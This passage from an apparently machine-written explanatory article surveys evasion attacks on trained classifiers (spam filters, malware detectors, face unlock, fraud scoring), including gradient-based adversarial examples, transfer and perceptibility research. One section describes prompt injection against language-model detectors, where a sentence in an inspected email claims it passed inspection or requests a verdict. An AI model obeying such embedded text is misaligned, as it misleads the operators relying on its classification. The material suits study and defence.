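# Why crafted inputs get past AI-based detection and authentication while looking natural

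## What these systems decide, and what it means to evade them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, such as "spam" for an email or "safe" for a file. In a trained classifier, a learning algorithm uses examples to set the numerical values (the parameters) that determine the class, so a programmer doesn't have to write out the conditions one by one. Companies and public bodies use trained classifiers where they have more emails, files, faces or payments than people could check. An evasion attack is an attempt to make a classifier assign the wrong class by altering an input at the time of use, without changing the classifier or its training data. Very often the altered input still looks ordinary to a person.

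Such classifiers do three jobs. Detection means deciding whether an item belongs to an unwanted class, such as spam. Authentication means deciding whether a person is who they claim to be, as a phone does when it unlocks for its owner's face. Authorisation means deciding whether a person or a request may proceed. For example, a bank may approve a card payment, refuse it or ask for more proof.

### From input to action

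The three jobs work in much the same way. For the email, software first converts the message into a list of numbers, called its features. In a simple filter, these are a 1 or a 0 for each word in a long vocabulary, depending on whether the word occurs in the message. The set of all possible lists is called the feature space. The classifier uses only the features, so it treats two messages with the same features identically, however different they look to a reader. It computes a score from the features and compares that score with a threshold. The result triggers an action, in this case sending the message to the inbox or the junk folder.

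Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, spell out the arithmetic for naive Bayes, a type of classifier common in early spam filters. The training emails show how often each word turns up in spam and how often in legitimate mail. The logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies is the word's contribution, positive for words more typical of spam and negative for words more typical of honest mail. The filter adds the contributions to a constant for how common spam is overall:

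score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Here xᵢ is the value of the i-th feature, and the score is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If losing a real email is ten times as bad as letting one spam message through, and correct decisions do no harm, the filter should junk a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed ten to one, a probability of about 91%.

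A phone follows the same steps to decide whether to unlock. Its features are an embedding, a list of numbers that a recognition model computes from the camera image. The score measures how close this list is to the one the phone saved when its owner set it up, and the phone unlocks if the score is above the threshold. For the card payment, the features might be the amount, the country, the hour and the customer's recent purchases. The score is an estimate of the risk of fraud, and the bank may well set two thresholds, so that it asks for a code when the score is moderate and refuses the payment only when the score is high.

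### Two kinds of error

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Its false-negative rate is the share of unwanted items it misses. The table lists ten invented emails, five harmless and five unwanted, in order of score, with the outcome at two thresholds.

| Email | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note from a colleague | harmless | 0.05 | passes | passes |
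| Meeting invitation | harmless | 0.12 | passes | passes |
| Bank statement notice | harmless | 0.30 | passes | passes |
| Fake invoice | unwanted | 0.40 | missed | missed |
| Shop newsletter | harmless | 0.55 | wrongly flagged | passes |
| Fake parcel notice | unwanted | 0.64 | flagged | missed |
| Charity prize draw | harmless | 0.72 | wrongly flagged | passes |
| Fake password reset | unwanted | 0.81 | flagged | flagged |
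| Loan offer | unwanted | 0.90 | flagged | flagged |
| Pill advertisement | unwanted | 0.97 | flagged | flagged |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags two of the five harmless emails and misses one of the five unwanted ones, so the false-positive rate is 40% and the false-negative rate is 20%. At 0.8, the false-positive rate falls to 0% and the false-negative rate rises to 40%. No threshold brings both to zero, because the fake invoice scores lower than the newsletter and the prize draw.

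Engineers draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a plot of the true-positive rate (the share of unwanted items caught, or one minus the false-negative rate) against the false-positive rate. The thresholds in the table give two points on the curve: 80% caught with 40% false positives, and 60% caught with none. Lowering the threshold from top to bottom traces the whole curve, from nothing flagged to everything flagged. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen unwanted item outscores a randomly chosen harmless one. Among the ten emails, the spam email scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the area is 0.88; guessing would give 0.5. Neither the curve nor the area shows how many of the flagged emails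 are really spam, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are malicious.

Dalvi and colleagues model an adversary who alters malicious items and leaves innocent ones alone. At a fixed threshold, this raises the false-negative rate without changing the false-positive rate. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (Li, 2024) reports an experiment with a neural network that detects Android malware. On unaltered apps, the network was 98.35% accurate, with a false-negative rate of 9.73% and a false-positive rate of 1.29%. When the experimenters altered malware while keeping it functional, versions of the network misclassified 63% to 69% of samples, depending on the proportion of malware in their training data. The network's accuracy on unaltered apps did not reveal this weakness. A defender can lower the threshold to catch some of the missed items,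 but this causes more false positives among honest users.

An attacker can anticipate that move. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out that a sample that barely passes is caught as soon as the defender lowers the threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore makes the score as low as possible within a limit on how much the item may change. Formally, the attacker finds the x that minimises g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max, where g is the score, x⁰ is the original malicious item and d measures the distance between x and x⁰. The distance measure depends on the application. For spam, it could be the number of words altered, since a message with too many changes no longer carries its meaning.

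### Whom the attacker has to resemble

Evading a detector means resembling the ordinary class. This is easy in one respect, because that class is large and varied, and a spammer can imitate any legitimate email. Biggio and colleagues used this in their attack by adding a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate samples, which they call mimicry. The term helps an attacker who has only an estimate of the detector's score, because the estimate is more reliable where legitimate samples are dense than in regions of the feature space where the training data held few examples. The drawback is that imitating legitimate samples may take more changes than lowering the score by the shortest route.

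Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone with their face needs a high score, whereas a spammer needs a low one. The phone gives a high score only to a face whose list of numbers is close to the owner's, so an ordinary face won't work. The thief benefits from a false match, in which the system accepts the wrong person, while a spammer benefits when the filter misses spam. False non-matches lock the owner out. Raising the threshold keeps more impostors out of the phone, though in a spam filter it lets more spam through.

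The rule has exceptions. A person on a watchlist who walks past a camera wants to match nobody, and in that respect is more like the spammer. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition in which printed eyeglass frames let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as somebody else. Authorisation falls between the two cases. A thief with a stolen card wants the payment to look ordinary, but if the bank scores payments against each customer's habits, it has to look ordinary for that customer.

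Some people evade these systems for reasons other than theft or spam. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (Shams, Nassi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for pedestrians to avoid being picked out by software in street footage. It found that the confidence of pedestrian detectors varied with the light and with a person's distance and angle to the camera. Routes that avoided the places where confidence was high lowered the highest confidence along the way by up to 0.09, and the average by up to 0.13, compared with direct and random paths. These reductions are modest, and whether they hide anyone depends on how close the confidence is to the detection threshold. When the researchers let the threshold vary with location, the reduction in highest confidence disappeared for one widely used detector and the reduction in average confidence shrank to 0.08.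 People who respell a banned word to get a post past a censor's filter are also evading a detector, in the same technical sense. The literature calls all of these people attackers, whether or not they are in the right.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Evasion happens after training, whereas poisoning happens during training, when the attacker plants or changes training examples, or tampers with the model itself, so that the finished classifier makes errors that suit them. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by hiding a sales pitch among innocent words. If the filter keeps training on incoming mail, the spammer can also poison it by flooding it with messages until it treats those innocent words as signs of spam. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists evasion and data poisoning separately among eleven types of attack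 on AI systems.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to cause a misclassification, and the alteration is called the perturbation. Some definitions are narrower than others. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) requires that the altered input x̃ look natural and that its distance ‖x − x̃‖ from the real example x be small, so that two pictures of a panda, for instance, can look identical. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues covers any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. This wider definition seems to suit security better, because programs and emails can't be altered by tiny amounts in many places, as the pixels of a photograph can. It also separates the size of a change from how natural the result looks. A spammer who pastes three paragraphs of a novel under an advertisement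 has made a large change, but the reader can still follow the advertisement.

Attackers who know more about their target can more easily find a perturbation that works. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, divide the relevant knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker has all of it. A grey-box attacker has some, typically the features and the kind of algorithm but neither the data nor the parameters. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's answers, which may be scores or only decisions. Biggio and Roli doubt that a black-box attacker ever starts with no knowledge of the target. For example, if a malware detector scores programs by how they behave when they run, adding code that never executes doesn't change the score, so the attacker must at least find out which kind of feature matters. Researchers study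 white-box attacks mainly to learn how bad the worst case is. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as more practical because they need only the interface that every user has.

### How the field began

Spammers were evading filters before researchers had a theory of evasion. Dalvi and colleagues recount that naive Bayes filters did well at first, until spammers began to insert words typical of honest mail and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Their 2004 paper treated this as a game in which each side weighs gains against losses. The adversary looks for the changes that sacrifice the least while bringing the score under the threshold, and makes them only if getting through is worth more than what they sacrifice. An email edited so heavily that it no longer sells the product is of no use to a spammer. Lowd and Meek soon published further work on spam filters. Biggio and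 Roli date the research field from these papers, but mention that Matsumoto and colleagues had already fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material. In 2005 spammers moved their text into images. Filter makers responded with software that read the text, and spammers then added random noise like that in the distorted puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

Until 2013 the published attacks covered mostly linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the spam filter does, and a few related types. Biggio and colleagues then extended them to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, and showed that detectors of malicious PDF files were easy to evade. In the same year Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that imperceptible changes to an image could alter a deep network's answer at will, and that the same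 altered images often misled networks with different designs or training data. They coined the term adversarial examples. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors, credits Biggio's group with the earlier discovery, while Vassilev and colleagues describe the discoveries as independent. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that many people took the results for a flaw of deep networks, although linear classifiers have the same problem. The exposed systems now include detectors of malware, network intrusion and phishing pages, and checks on users' identity. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verified benefit claimants for several US states, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. These attempts used masks, deepfakes and other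 people's pictures, either shown to a real camera (presentation attacks) or substituted for the camera's data (injection attacks). They also cite a study of a commercial phishing detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using the kind of optimisation that Biggio and Szegedy introduced.

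## Why a trained classifier leaves room for crafted inputs

A classifier is trained on examples of what people usually send, photograph or install, so training does very little to correct its answers to inputs that nobody would produce by accident. An attacker can search among those inputs for ones the classifier gets wrong. It is harder to explain why these inputs lie so close to ordinary ones, and why an input made for one model often misleads another, which researchers call transfer. Gorton and Lewis (2025) reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there was still no consensus on the mechanism after nearly a decade of intensive research.

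Szegedy and colleagues gave the earliest explanation. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), they thought of adversarial examples as pockets in the input space that ordinary data almost never reach. These pockets were compared to the rational numbers, which lie everywhere among the real numbers but take up no room. This view became less accepted when experiments showed that adversarial examples fill dense regions.

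### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Write a linear classifier's score as s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, with weights wᵢ and a constant b. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. A change of ηᵢ in feature i moves the score by wᵢηᵢ, which is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. Adding up the features gives

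largest possible shift = ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ stands for the sum of the sizes of the weights. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign.

A classifier might compute its score by adding up 1,000 features with weights of +0.02 or −0.02. If an attacker changes each feature by 0.05, each change shifts the score by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. When every change has the same sign as its weight, the score shifts by 1.0. When the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. Random noise of this size is practically never enough to move an item across a threshold 0.5 away, but the attacker's matched changes are. A classifier can therefore cope well with dirty lenses and poor connections and still be easy to evade.

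An attacker can treat a deep network as linear near the input and use the gradient, which measures how fast the training error rises as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, it made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of images. A change that size is visible, though people can still read the digits. On photographs, changing pixels by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered a large network's answer. Training on random noise gave almost no protection, as two networks trained that way still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits.

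*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as the generally accepted one. Later measurements counted against the explanation's central assumption. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the linear explanation is right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the adversarial direction tends to cross more pieces than a random direction.

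A small experiment in *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) gives an idea of how much the curvature matters. They attacked a digit classifier that was 98.63% accurate on unaltered images, using the single-step method and a method that recomputes the gradient over 20 small steps. At ε = 0.02 the two attacks left nearly the same accuracy, 97.67% and 97.58%. At ε = 0.15 the single step left 60.20% and the repeated steps 32.47%. Recomputing the gradient would gain little if the network were close to linear over that distance. So the linear approximation seems to hold very near an image and get worse further out, although the direction it gives the attacker still lowers accuracy.

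The formula also shows that many features alone don't cause the problem. If every pixel is split into four identical pixels, each with a quarter of the original weight, the classifier has four times as many features, but the ordinary scores and the largest possible shift stay the same. The problem depends on how large ε‖w‖₁ is compared with the distance between ordinary items and the threshold. The shift is comparatively large when the classifier spreads its weight over many features that each carry only a little evidence. The linear argument doesn't explain why training would produce such weights.

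### Useful but fragile features

One possible reason is that the weak evidence does help predict the right answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain predictive patterns that people don't notice. Training rewards accuracy, so the classifier uses these patterns along with features people do notice, such as ears and tails.

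"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number f(x) computed from the input and scaled to average zero. With y = +1 or −1 for the correct class, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays at or above some γ > 0 even after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every input. The paper calls useful features that fail this test non-robust, or fragile. Whether a feature is fragile depends on the changes the attacker can make. In a spam filter, the word "meeting" may be good evidence of honest mail, but it can be fragile because a spammer can easily add it.

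To test whether fragile features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog, for example, very slightly until a trained classifier classified it as a cat. They then labelled the altered image "cat", and they altered and relabelled the rest of the training set in the same way. To a person, the new collection looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. In one version they picked each new label at random. In the other they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so a classifier that relied on what people see would learn to give the wrong answer. They trained a fresh classifier on the new collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The table gives the accuracy on two image collections.

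| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The tiny alterations must have carried information that holds for real cats.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies to this work, Goh (2019) checked whether faint traces of robust features had slipped into the altered images. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label set, so leakage probably explains some of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-label set, it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% is the better evidence.

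Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without altering any images. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on only these mislabeled images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. Wallace concludes that a trained model's wrong labels carry information about that model, so the second network partly copies the first. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this but argue that the second network copies features, and that it could not do well on real images if those features were useless.

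The most significant reply is Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He searched for alterations that fooled one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still gave the right answer. His attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. New networks trained on images altered this way and labelled with the wrong class reached only 2.5% accuracy on the true labels, because they had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network rather than features useful for classification. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that removing such quirks wouldn't remove the vulnerability, because the useful but fragile features would remain.

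### Too few examples, too many dimensions

Quirks can come from too little training data. Suppose an item has 10,000 features, each of which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A single example of the first class, used as the list of weights, makes a good linear classifier. The average score for that class is about 10,000 and the noise in the score is about 2,550, so more than 99.9% of new items fall on the correct side of zero. But the weights are mostly noise, and their sizes add up to about 40,700. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.5, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, can therefore shift the score by about 20,000, which puts almost every item in the wrong class.

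Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise in the weights. The average score stays at 10,000, but the attacker can now shift it by only about 7,500, and the classifier is still right more than 99% of the time under attack. In this invented case, the classifier needs only one example to be accurate but several more to be robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues made the general argument in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). It explains why weights can be large in total yet carry little evidence, which the linear account did not explain.

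More data doesn't help if training fits the errors in it. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was trained on 10,000 images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, right and wrong. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image, though it was still robust after a single pass through the data. The vulnerability here came entirely from fitting the wrong labels, since the data had no fragile features in any ordinary sense.

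A geometric argument is more pessimistic. It assumes that data is spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and that a classifier is wrong on one round patch covering 1% of the surface. In three dimensions, a typical point is about 1.3 away from the patch. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, wherever the pole is placed, so a patch centered on the pole has to extend almost to the equator to cover 1%. Half of all points are then within about 0.07 of an error, although two random points are about 1.4 apart. By a theorem of geometry, a round patch has fewer points near it than any other region of the same size, so no other arrangement of the errors would keep them farther from most points. On such data, every classifier with a 1% error rate therefore has errors very close to most inputs, however it was trained.

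Ilyas and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues' *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) among the arguments of this type. The result depends on data that fill the space, but photographs and programs are highly structured and occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Nakkiran's black and white images have as many pixels as CIFAR-10 photographs, but they form two tight clusters far apart, and a robust classifier exists for them.

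Ilyas and colleagues also have evidence from real photographs. They rebuilt a training set to keep mainly the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images, even though the images had as many dimensions as before, so high dimension can't be the whole cause. The geometric argument is best understood as showing how much damage even a small error rate can do when the data are widely spread.

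### Features that share space

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, and a concept such as "wheel" often corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. Networks can store more concepts than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. If concept i has activity aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length one, reading off concept j gives

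aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The second part, interference from other concepts, is usually small because an ordinary input activates few concepts at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many concepts that overlap with one that is absent from the image. Fifty of them, each with an activity of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.1, add 0.5 to the absent concept's reading. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear argument, applied inside the network.

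Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. More superposition generally made the reconstruction easier to disrupt, though vulnerability dipped where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs also reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether such training reduces superposition, and only through an indirect measure, so their evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is limited to toy networks.

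Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made the prediction more exact in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built small classifiers with more classes than internal dimensions and calculated from the overlaps which input changes should do the most damage. Then they ran a standard attack that didn't use this calculation. The changes it found matched the predicted ones with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, but that vulnerability can also arise without it.

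Elimadi (2026) makes the link to fragile features in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. He gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Networks trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while at the two sparsest settings ordinary networks kept all 100. On this account, robust training discards fragile features, and the remaining ones need less overlap. The design made this result likely. A weak feature never exceeded 0.2, while the attacker could change each input by a total of a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 or more, which was enough to swamp any weak feature easily. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation and says the next step is to test real networks.

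### Why one input misleads several models

An explanation of crafted inputs has to account for why separately trained networks, which have different parameters, share weaknesses. The pockets described by Szegedy and colleagues don't explain this, and neither does geometry, which implies that most inputs have errors nearby but not that those errors are in the same place for every classifier. If sampling noise causes the weaknesses, attacks should mostly fail to transfer from one classifier to another. In the invented example with 10,000 features, suppose two classifiers are each built from a different single training example. The change that shifts the first classifier's score by 20,000 shifts the second's by only about 800, which is too little to matter against an average score of 10,000.

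The explanations that do account for transfer all rely on something the two models share. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* suggests that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Goodfellow and colleagues used a deep network to make adversarial images of digits, then tested a simple linear classifier on them. Among the images that both models got wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a strongly non-linear classifier, the equivalent figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

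Ilyas and colleagues argue that the same adversarial examples can fool different models because the models learn from similar data. Two models trained on photographs of cats will pick up similar fragile features, so an alteration that imitates those features will fool both. The researchers trained five network designs on their fixed-label images. The better a design learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples from the original network misled ordinary networks of that design.

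Nakkiran's images support this by showing the opposite case. When he aimed at a particular wrong class, standard adversarial examples transferred to a new network 52.1% of the time. His specially constructed ones, from which new networks learned nothing useful, transferred 0.8% of the time. Transfer therefore depends partly on how the attacker searches. Standard methods tend to find features that models share, unless the attacker deliberately avoids them.

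Superposition, in which a model's representations of different concepts overlap, may be part of the mechanism. In the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, correlations in the data influenced which concepts overlapped. As these overlaps became more alike across models, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. The data were synthetic, but the result fits well with the fragile-feature account, because similar data lead to similar overlaps. It would also explain why an attacker can often prepare an input on a substitute model for use against the target.

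### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

Besides being vulnerable to carefully chosen small changes, a security classifier may have cruder gaps that come from how its training data was collected. Suppose a company takes its malicious programs from a public archive and its harmless ones from its own office computers. The harmless programs may nearly all carry the same publisher's signature or use the same language. A classifier can then score very well by recognising that signature or language, and a test set collected in the same way won't reveal the mistake. Such a pattern is a shortcut, which predicts the label in the collected data but has little to do with whether a program is harmful. Unlike the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, a shortcut may stop working as soon as the classifier meets programs from elsewhere. An attacker who happens to use the right language or format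 can get past the classifier without optimising anything.

Classifiers also give answers about inputs unlike anything in their training data. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the threshold, so the classifier can be most confident far from any example it was trained on. In an appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues report giving a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise. It assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half, and its average confidence in these answers was 92.8%.

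How useful such inputs are depends on what the attacker needs. One network labelled 45.3% of the noise images it mistook for digits as fives, and none as eights. An odd input might well get past a detector, but it is unlikely to match one particular person's face.

A defender can add a second check that rejects unfamiliar inputs. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested two such checks on image classifiers. The checks caught close to 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images. When the researchers optimised the unfamiliar images so that the classifier would mistake them for a chosen class, the checks missed up to 99.8%. A check that works well against accidents can therefore fail against an attacker, for the same reason that a classifier can resist random noise but still be fooled by an aligned change.

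Crude changes often fail, too. Hummel and colleagues replaced some letters with digits in a few spam messages, then added stray spaces and a polite closing phrase. Their spam classifier, which was 98.75% accurate on ordinary messages, still recognised all of the altered messages as spam. The researchers had chosen the changes in advance without looking for weak points, and the sample was small, so the result is only weak evidence of how a determined spammer would fare. It does suggest that an attacker who doesn't optimise the changes has to find a gap in that particular classifier by chance.

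### When the inspected text is also an instruction

Detectors built on general-purpose language models can also follow instructions contained in the text they are checking. An operator might send the model an instruction such as "decide whether the following email is an attempt at fraud", followed by the email. The model receives both as one continuous text. Its developers trained it to follow instructions that appear in text, and although they can also train it to give priority to the operator's part, the model has to learn where that part ends and can get this wrong. A sentence in the email that claims the message has already passed inspection, or asks for a particular verdict, may therefore act as an instruction as well as evidence.

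This is a form of prompt injection, the use of text to make a language model depart from its operator's instructions. Kiribuchi and colleagues list prompt injection and evasion as separate types of attack, but the two overlap when a language model works as a detector, because the injected text leads to a wrong classification. The mechanism still differs, since the added sentence doesn't have to be small or fitted to the model's weights, and the attacker can write it without a gradient. It exploits the model's ability to take on a new task from written instructions instead of training on thousands of examples, which is also what made the model attractive as a detector.

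Some detectors that contain a language model are not exposed in this way. Hummel and colleagues built their spam classifier by further training a small language model to separate spam from legitimate mail. The classifier outputs only a probability and takes no instructions from the text it reads. A request in the message can still change the score, but only as any other words would. If a detector does take instructions from text, the same plain sentence might work on several models, even if they don't share similar weights or fragile features, because their developers trained all of them to follow instructions.

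## What looking natural means, and to whom

A crafted input that misleads a classifier can still fail if it looks odd to the next system or person that examines it. An automatic filter may reject inputs that differ too much from the usual ones, and a human reviewer may look at items the software is unsure about. If the input targets a person, such as an employee who receives a fake invoice, that person has to believe it. These audiences have different information, so an input can look natural to one and strange to another.

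A phishing page, which imitates a company's website to collect passwords or card numbers, may have to get past all three. Software scans the page, an analyst may inspect it if the score is borderline, and the victim has to trust it enough to type in a password. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, point out that such a page has to keep both its appearance and its function, whereas an altered image only has to look right and altered malware only has to work. A person who opens an infected file normally never sees its code.

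When someone holds a picture up to a locked phone with no one watching, the picture can look absurd as long as the software accepts it. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) mentions automated border control as another use of face recognition. If an officer is watching the gates, a traveller who wants to mislead the camera can't look too strange.

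Attackers don't always want to deceive the human reader. Social platforms often screen posts automatically and send uncertain ones to human reviewers. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) studies posts in which readers are meant to notice the abuse that the filter misses.

### The size of a change

Most research on images uses the size of the change as a stand-in for how natural the result looks. Let δᵢ be the change to pixel i. The two most common measures are

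L∞ norm = max |δᵢ|  and  L2 norm = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, while the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. In a greyscale picture of 100 × 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, brightening every pixel by 4 lightens the whole picture faintly and gives an L∞ norm of 4 and an L2 norm of √(10,000 × 16) = 400. Changing only a block of four pixels by 200 makes an obvious speck and gives an L∞ norm of 200, but the L2 norm is the same, √(4 × 40,000) = 400.

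Both norms can be very poor measures of how much a change affects what people see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which people hardly notice although the norms are usually large. If the picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the move reverses every pixel, and the L2 norm is 25,500. A change with a small norm can also alter what people see in an image, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges. On a scanned invoice, deleting a decimal point alters only a few pixels but turns 45.00 into 4500.

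Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people notice image changes made within L∞ limits. They showed 330 people photographs of birds, some unaltered and some altered within limits of 1, 2, 4 or 8 on the 0–255 scale. Participants nearly always missed the changes at a limit of 1, but recognised most altered images at 4 and over 80% at 8. Attacks within the limit of 1 still cut the accuracy of one bird classifier, trained without any defence, from 73.72% to 0.15%.

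How often people notice alterations can vary widely at the same limit. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people told to look for alterations flagged only 27.4% of altered images at a limit of 8, and 42% at 16. The pictures and attacks differed from those in Redgrave and Czajka's study, whose participants had seen a heavily altered example beforehand. The attack method also matters. In a further test, ten people were asked to pick the 20 most altered of 40 images, all made with a limit of 16. They picked 84% of the images made by one method and about 30% of those made by each of two others.

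### Similarity to the original

Researchers have tried measures that come closer to human vision. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small regions of two images. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) used SSIM instead of a norm to limit how much an attack could change an image. Their attacks could still mislead classifiers trained to resist attacks, and the images looked better than those from an established attack. A newer measure, LPIPS, compares a trained network's internal responses to the two images.

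Lower values on such measures don't prove that people will miss a change. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a fall in LPIPS only as a fall in measured distortion. LPIPS depends on a trained network, so an attacker might also be able to mislead the measure. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) proposes testing for this weakness by taking two distorted copies of an image, imperceptibly changing the copy that scores as closer to the original, and checking whether the ranking reverses.

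A more basic limitation is that norms and perceptual measures both compare an altered input with its original, which reviewers and victims seldom have. The human studies often give participants the original too. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning saw altered and original images side by side. They picked out the altered image 94.5% of the time when a standard method had changed one patch of it, but only 4.2% of the time when the attacker had also optimised the patch to be hard to see. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), 15 audio and multimedia researchers with good equipment compared pairs of speech clips. They did not do significantly better than guessing at telling altered clips from originals, although the alterations made the output of noise-removal software unintelligible. With so few listeners, this is only preliminary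 evidence that people can't hear the difference.

If people can't detect an alteration with the original beside it, a victim who gets only the altered version won't detect it either. But a photograph with slightly warmer colours may be easy to tell from the original and still look ordinary on its own.

### Meaning and likelihood

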